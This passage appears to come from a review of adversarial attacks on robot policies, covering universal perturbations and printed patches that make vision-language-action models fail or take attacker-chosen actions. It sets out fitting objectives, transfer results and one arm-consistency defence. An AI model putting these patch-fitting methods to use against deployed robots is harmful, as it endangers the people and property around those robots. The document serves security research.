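Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured both task failure and how often the robot took the chosen action. They used an image generator to make natural-looking patches that steer OpenVLA towards a chosen action, such as staying still. When the attackers had access to the weights, the patch made the robot fail every LIBERO task. But the robot's action matched the target in only 82% of steps on average, and in 61% in the task group where the patch worked least well. Without a patch, the actions matched in 25% of steps. When the attackers could only query the model, they matched in 67%.

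A 100% failure rate can therefore occur even when control over the agent's actions is quite incomplete, as the 85% result in Atari also suggests. Han and colleagues attribute the higher match rate to the optimised pattern rather than the mere presence of a patch, but they don't report a match rate for an ordinary patch. An ordinary patch did raise the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%.

### A faint perturbation shared by all tasks and cameras

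*SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest recent counterpart to CopyCAT's masks. It attacked eight world action models, which predict upcoming video along with the robot's movements. For each model, Dai, Wang and colleagues fitted one perturbation of at most 4 grey levels and added it to every frame from every camera in every task. The perturbation was meant to push one of the robot's movement values to the largest value in the data set, and the other values were left unconstrained.

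Because the movements are continuous, Dai and colleagues measured how far the value moved towards the target at each step, as a percentage of half its range. On LIBERO, the average shift was 56% to 91% in three models, but only 18% to 20% in a fourth, LingBot-VA. On RoboTwin, a second simulated benchmark with 50 tasks, it was 29% to 85%. Noise with the same budget never shifted the value by more than 2% in either direction. LingBot-VA still failed at least 89% of its tasks under the attack, so here too the robot could fail without the attacker having much control over it.

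An average shift doesn't show how often the robot reached the target value, and a robot already close to that value can't move much farther toward it. Dai and colleagues also compared their perturbation with one recomputed for every input, which barely shifted the value. But the recomputed perturbation wasn't aimed at a target, so the comparison doesn't show how much control the attacker loses by keeping the perturbation fixed.

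Their study offers a clue to why one perturbation works in so many states. In six of the models, they reset 1,024 neurons, 0.36% of those in the layers they examined, to their values without the attack. This removed 72% to 96% of the push towards the target, while resetting the same number of random neurons removed at most 4%. Resetting worked just as well on a task when they had chosen the neurons without using data from it. The perturbation therefore seems to act through much the same part of the network whatever the robot is doing.

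However, Dai and colleagues left tasks out only when choosing the neurons. They fitted the perturbation itself to frames from the same groups of tasks they tested it on, so its ability to steer the robot in an entirely new task remains untested.

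## How far does transfer between states hold for robots and camera images?

Most of an Atari screen stays the same throughout a game, and one episode looks much like the next, so Atari experiments may make reusing a perturbation look easier than it is. Images from a robot's camera vary more, because objects change position, size and angle as the robot moves, and the light can change. Fixed perturbations and patches have still made robots fail in scenes and tasks that the attackers did not use to fit them. But nearly all of these robots learned by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards, and few of the experiments compare the fixed attack with a recomputed perturbation.

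### Why a printed patch has to work in many states

An attacker who prints a patch and mounts it near a robot can't change it as the robot moves. In state s, the patch changes the camera image by

η(s) = K(s) ⊙ [R(p, s) − s]

Here p is the printed pattern, R(p, s) is how the pattern looks to the camera in state s, and K(s) is 1 at the pixels the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

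Although a patch's pattern is fixed, the perturbation η(s) changes when the robot turns, because the patch covers different pixels and appears at a different size, tilt and brightness. The patch can therefore fail even if the network's gradient hasn't changed. Ordinary perturbations of photographs failed in a similar way when Park and colleagues shifted them. However, a patch can have any content, so it can change the pixels it covers much more than a faint perturbation spread over the image.

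To make a patch work from many views, attackers optimise it over random transformations. They simulate many views and look for a pattern that works on average. Xiao and colleagues minimised

Σᵢ Σⱼ −log π(a′ | Tⱼ[s ⊙ (1 − Kᵢ) + p ⊙ Kᵢ])

where a′ is the action they wanted the robot to take. Each Kᵢ is a randomly placed rectangle that shows part of p, and each Tⱼ randomly changes the brightness, contrast or rotation of the image.

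The gradient of this sum is the sum of the gradients for all the simulated views. Changes to the pattern that help in only a few views contribute little, while changes that help in most of them add up, as with averaging over states in the earlier worked example. The drawback is also similar, because the resulting pattern works less well in each view than one made for that view alone. The transformations add no new scenes, so an attacker who expects the surroundings to change needs frames that show different surroundings.

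### A patch against a reward-trained robot

Xiao and colleagues tested their patch on an Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera. They had trained a DQN to drive it around a closed playground, where it earned 3 points for each move forward and lost 10 for hitting anything. The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right, and a′ was the worst of these actions in the original image. They printed the pattern, cut out a random piece and mounted it in five positions relative to the robot. For each position they tried 50 viewing angles, from 60 degrees on one side to 60 degrees on the other. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, which presumably means that the robot took action a′.

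| Attacker's access to the network | Front | Left | Right | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 55% | 33% | 37% | 42% | 48% |
| Queries only | 50% | 29% | 31% | 33% | 38% |

The same pattern therefore kept some effect over a wide range of views, but these rates are hard to interpret without a control. The paper does not report how often the robot made the same mistakes in front of an ordinary picture, and a robot choosing at random among three actions would take the intended one a third of the time. It also doesn't compare the pattern with one refitted for each angle, so we can't tell how many of the pattern's failures come from the change of view. Finally, it reports how often the robot took wrong actions, but not how much reward it lost.

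### Universal perturbations against cloned policies

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, without any reward. Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, fitted universal perturbations to five kinds of cloned policy:

- Plain behaviour cloning predicts the next action directly.
- LSTM-GMM adds a memory and can represent several good actions at once.
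- Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores many randomly sampled actions and takes the best.
- A diffusion policy starts from random actions and refines them in steps.
- VQ-BET uses a transformer to choose from a learned set of action codes.

The simulated tasks were lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can to another bin (Can), fitting a square nut over a rod (Square) and pushing a T-shaped block to a target (Push-T). Objects started in random positions. In the first three tasks, one of the two cameras sat on the robot's wrist, so its view changed as the arm moved. The perturbation budget was 16 grey levels, about six times the largest in Tekgul and colleagues' main Atari experiments. Each cell in the table shows the success rate under a random perturbation on the left and under a universal perturbation fitted to that policy and task on the right.

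| Policy | Lift | Can | Square | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 0.96 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.42 → 0.00 | 0.60 → 0.10 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.84 → 0.00 | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.09 |
| IBC | 0.80 → 0.64 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.64 → 0.14 |
| Diffusion policy | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.98 → 0.00 | 0.82 → 0.14 |
| VQ-BET | 0.98 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.04 | 0.64 → 0.00 | 0.55 → 0.08 |

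If a universal perturbation cuts success to zero, a recomputed one can't do more damage, so the retained effect is at least 1. This may only mean the budget was large, as in Pong. But Patil and colleagues report that every policy except IBC still lost much of its performance at 4 grey levels.

They suggest that random sampling protects IBC. The evidence is thin, because IBC rarely succeeded at Can or Square even without an attack, and for Push-T the paper gives its success under attack as 0.14 in one table and 0.57 in another. Versions of the paper also differ on how robust the diffusion policy is. One ranks it as the most robust of the five and suggests that predicting many actions at a time protects it, because it was easier to attack when it predicted fewer. The version with the figures above ranks IBC as more robust, and its diffusion policy fails completely in three tasks.

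The harm from a poorly fitting perturbation depends heavily on the task. In Lift, the diffusion policy succeeded every time under perturbations fitted to the other four policies. In Can, two of the four cut its success rate to 0.42 and a third cut it to 0.72. Lift leaves more room for error because the robot only has to grip a cube and raise it. A can is harder to grasp, and the robot must also place it in a small bin. A perturbation might therefore shift the robot's movements equally in both tasks but cause failures only in Can.

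Patil and colleagues also applied perturbations fitted in Lift to the other tasks. In Can, success fell by 40% for LSTM-GMM and 45% for the diffusion policy, but not at all for VQ-BET, although they write that it fell by at least 40% for all three. In Square, success fell by 39%, 7% and 11%, respectively. The same perturbations had cut success by 100% in Lift, so much of the effect disappeared in the new tasks. But each task seems to have had its own trained network, in which case the network changed as well as the scene.

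### Separating new scenes from new networks

The earlier tests of patches on OpenVLA, which also learned from demonstrations, had the same problem because they used a separate version of the network for each group of LIBERO tasks.

An experiment by Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, helps separate the two changes. They fitted a patch to an OpenVLA network on LIBERO's Long tasks, placing it at random positions, skews and rotations. They then used it to attack two forms of OpenVLA-OFT, a variant with a different fine-tuning method. One form used a single network for all four task groups, and the other used a separate network for each group. The table also includes a patch, from the 2024 study of OpenVLA, that pushes one part of the robot's movement as far as possible from the correct value.

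| Success rate | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no patch | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| One network, new patch | 7% | 0% | 10% | 6% |
| One network, older patch | 35% | 82% | 27% | 21% |
| Four networks, no patch | 98% | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Four networks, new patch | 66% | 43% | 62% | 3% |
| Four networks, older patch | 94% | 86% | 61% | 3% |

With a single network, the new patch did about as much damage in the three unfamiliar task groups as in the Long tasks, but it did much less in those groups when the networks were separate. The weaker transfer therefore probably comes mostly from the change of network, not the change of scene. Still, a patch that works in one set of scenes may not work in another. Even with a single network, the older patch left a success rate of 82% in the Object tasks but only 21% in the Long tasks.

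Lu and colleagues fitted the patch on a different network from either form of OpenVLA-OFT, so these results may understate how well a patch works on the network it was fitted on. They used random positions during fitting but tested the patch in one place for each task group, chosen to avoid covering objects, so the test does not show how well the patch works when it is moved.

### The robot's own arm

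Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, suggest that one patch can work in so many tasks because the robot has to locate its own arm in the image in every task. They examined OpenVLA's internal features and found that one patch made the model respond as if there were a second arm at the patch's position, while another suppressed the features of the real arm.

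They also pasted a picture of a second robotic arm into the scene, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 53–78% to 1–7%, depending on the task group. Then they fitted patches under a constraint that kept the real arm's features close to normal. As they tightened the constraint, the patches became about as harmless as random noise. In the earlier worked example's terms, the arm could supply part of the gradient that all states share. The result with the pasted arm also suggests that a patch can transfer by showing something misleading, without exploiting a pattern too faint for people to see.

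All seven adversarial patches that Wang, Xu and Li fitted on the Spatial tasks left OpenVLA with at most 10% success in every task group. Results varied more on π0, which produces continuous movements in a different way. The strongest patch cut π0's success to 12% on the Spatial tasks, 25% on Object, 40% on Goal and 8% on Long, compared with 85% to 95% without a patch. A second patch cut success from 95% to 53% on the Spatial tasks but had no effect on the Object tasks, where success was 97%. Part of this difference may again come from the networks, if each task group had its own.

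A real arm controlled by OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch, but only 5 of 20 with one. Wang, Xu and Li then added a defence that uses the robot's joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. If the network's features place the arm elsewhere, the defence masks the suspicious part of the image. With this defence, the arm succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts despite the patch.

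### Fitting a patch to the first frames

Xiao and colleagues' attack on Atari and driving agents used the start of an episode to prepare a perturbation for the rest. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different team from the 2024 study, did the same with patches on OpenVLA in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Their attacker sees the first 10 to 40 frames, chooses the part of the image that gets most of the model's attention, and fits a patch there to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and make the arm swerve. The patch then stays fixed for the rest of the episode, which can last 220 to 520 steps.

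The table shows the share of episodes that failed, averaged over the four task groups. The older patch is the same type as the one in Lu and colleagues' comparison.

| Frames used for fitting | New patch | Older patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 24% |
| 20 | 73% | 42% |
| 30 | 81% | 59% |
| 40 | 81% | 56% |

More frames helped the attack only up to about 30. One reason may be that a longer wait leaves less of the episode to attack. In Wang, Xu and Li's experiment, where the attackers had data from whole tasks, the older type of patch made nearly every episode fail. It did far less when the attackers had only the opening frames, which suggests that those frames lack much of the information needed to make a patch that works later. But the two experiments also used different amounts of optimisation, so the number of frames may not explain the whole difference.

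The paper doesn't report how often these simulations fail without an attack. With ten frames, only 12% of the Long episodes failed under the older patch, which is puzzling because Wang, Xu and Li's OpenVLA failed 47% of them with no attack. The two papers may have chosen or counted episodes differently, so we can't subtract one's baseline from the other's results.

In a test with a real robot arm, the 2026 team printed an 18-centimetre patch and mounted it facing an overhead camera. In 50 attempts at each of two tasks, success fell from a baseline of 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other.

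### Changing light, clutter and camera

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, varied the surroundings more. They wrapped an adversarial texture around a sphere with a radius of 3 centimetres and placed the sphere at random in a simulated robot's workspace. While fitting the texture, they rotated it, shifted it around the sphere and changed its scale, contrast and brightness. They estimated gradients from the models' behaviour, without using the weights. They kept the texture fixed during testing.

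They attacked π0 and RDT, another model trained on demonstrations, in 13 tasks for two-armed robots. Each task had an easy version with a clear table and a hard version with random lighting, materials and irrelevant objects.

| Model and scenes | No sphere | With sphere |
|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 57% | 26% |
| RDT, hard | 34% | 2% |
| π0, easy | 75% | 36% |
| π0, hard | 35% | 2% |

Varying the scene did not protect the robots. The sphere cut their successes by roughly half in the easy scenes and by about 95% in the hard ones, though the loss in percentage points was no larger in the hard scenes. The larger relative loss isn't evidence that the texture transfers better when scenes vary, because robots that already struggle in the hard scenes may fail after a smaller disturbance.

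Success fell by 31 to 40 percentage points when all three cameras could see the sphere, compared with 14 to 19 points when only one could. On a real two-armed robot, average success over five tasks fell from 43% to 18% for RDT and from 60% to 28% for π0.

Yang and colleagues did not test a sphere with an ordinary texture. Any unexpected ball on the table might distract a robot or get in its way, which could explain part of the loss, especially in cluttered scenes. They also tested the sphere on the same tasks they had used to fit it.

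### Ordinary patches and recomputed perturbations

A patch can substantially raise a robot's failure rate even when its pattern is random. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a universal patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by about 75 percentage points compared with no patch, but by only 53 points compared with a patch of random noise. The noise patch therefore accounts for about 22 points, or nearly a third of the increase. Experiments without a random-noise control may overstate the effect of the fitted pattern by a similar amount.

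Comparisons between fixed perturbations and ones recomputed for each frame are harder to find. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested perturbations of at most 4 grey levels that appear to be specific to each frame. In some task groups they reduced success to nearly zero, about as much as the older type of fixed patch did. These results don't show how much of the effect a fixed perturbation retains, because a faint change to the image and a bright patch in one corner have very different perturbation budgets.

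The same paper shows that recomputing perturbations can be slow on large models. Each optimisation step took about 0.06 seconds, so the six steps in the main experiment take about 0.36 seconds, which limits the attack to fewer than three frames per second. Reusing a perturbation could save a lot of time against a model of this size, though it saves little against a small Atari network.

### What applies to agents trained by reward

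The fitting methods should carry over to reward-trained agents, since they need only the network's gradients or outputs, however it was trained. Patches that disrupt the image encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, seem the most likely to work. Lu and colleagues fitted their patch largely to these features rather than to the robot's actions, so it would distort them in much the same way in a reward-trained agent that used the same encoder with few changes. None of these studies tested such an agent.

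The failure rates are less likely to carry over from cloned policies to agents trained by reward. A cloned policy learns from states that the demonstrators visited, so a small error can lead it into situations it has no examples of, where it makes more errors. An agent trained by reward has practised from states that its own mistakes led to, so it may recover more often. A perturbation could therefore transfer equally well to both, changing as many actions in each, and still do less harm to the reward-trained agent.

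In these studies, the physical evidence on reward-trained agents that see through a camera comes from the toy robot. Xiao and colleagues' attack on the simulated driving agent doesn't test new surroundings, because they fitted the perturbation to the opening frames of the same drive. The simulated walkers and hoppers in earlier experiments received body measurements, so those results provide little evidence about changes in light or viewpoint. None of the studies tested whether a perturbation fitted in one room, or on one road, would still lower a reward-trained camera agent's reward in another.
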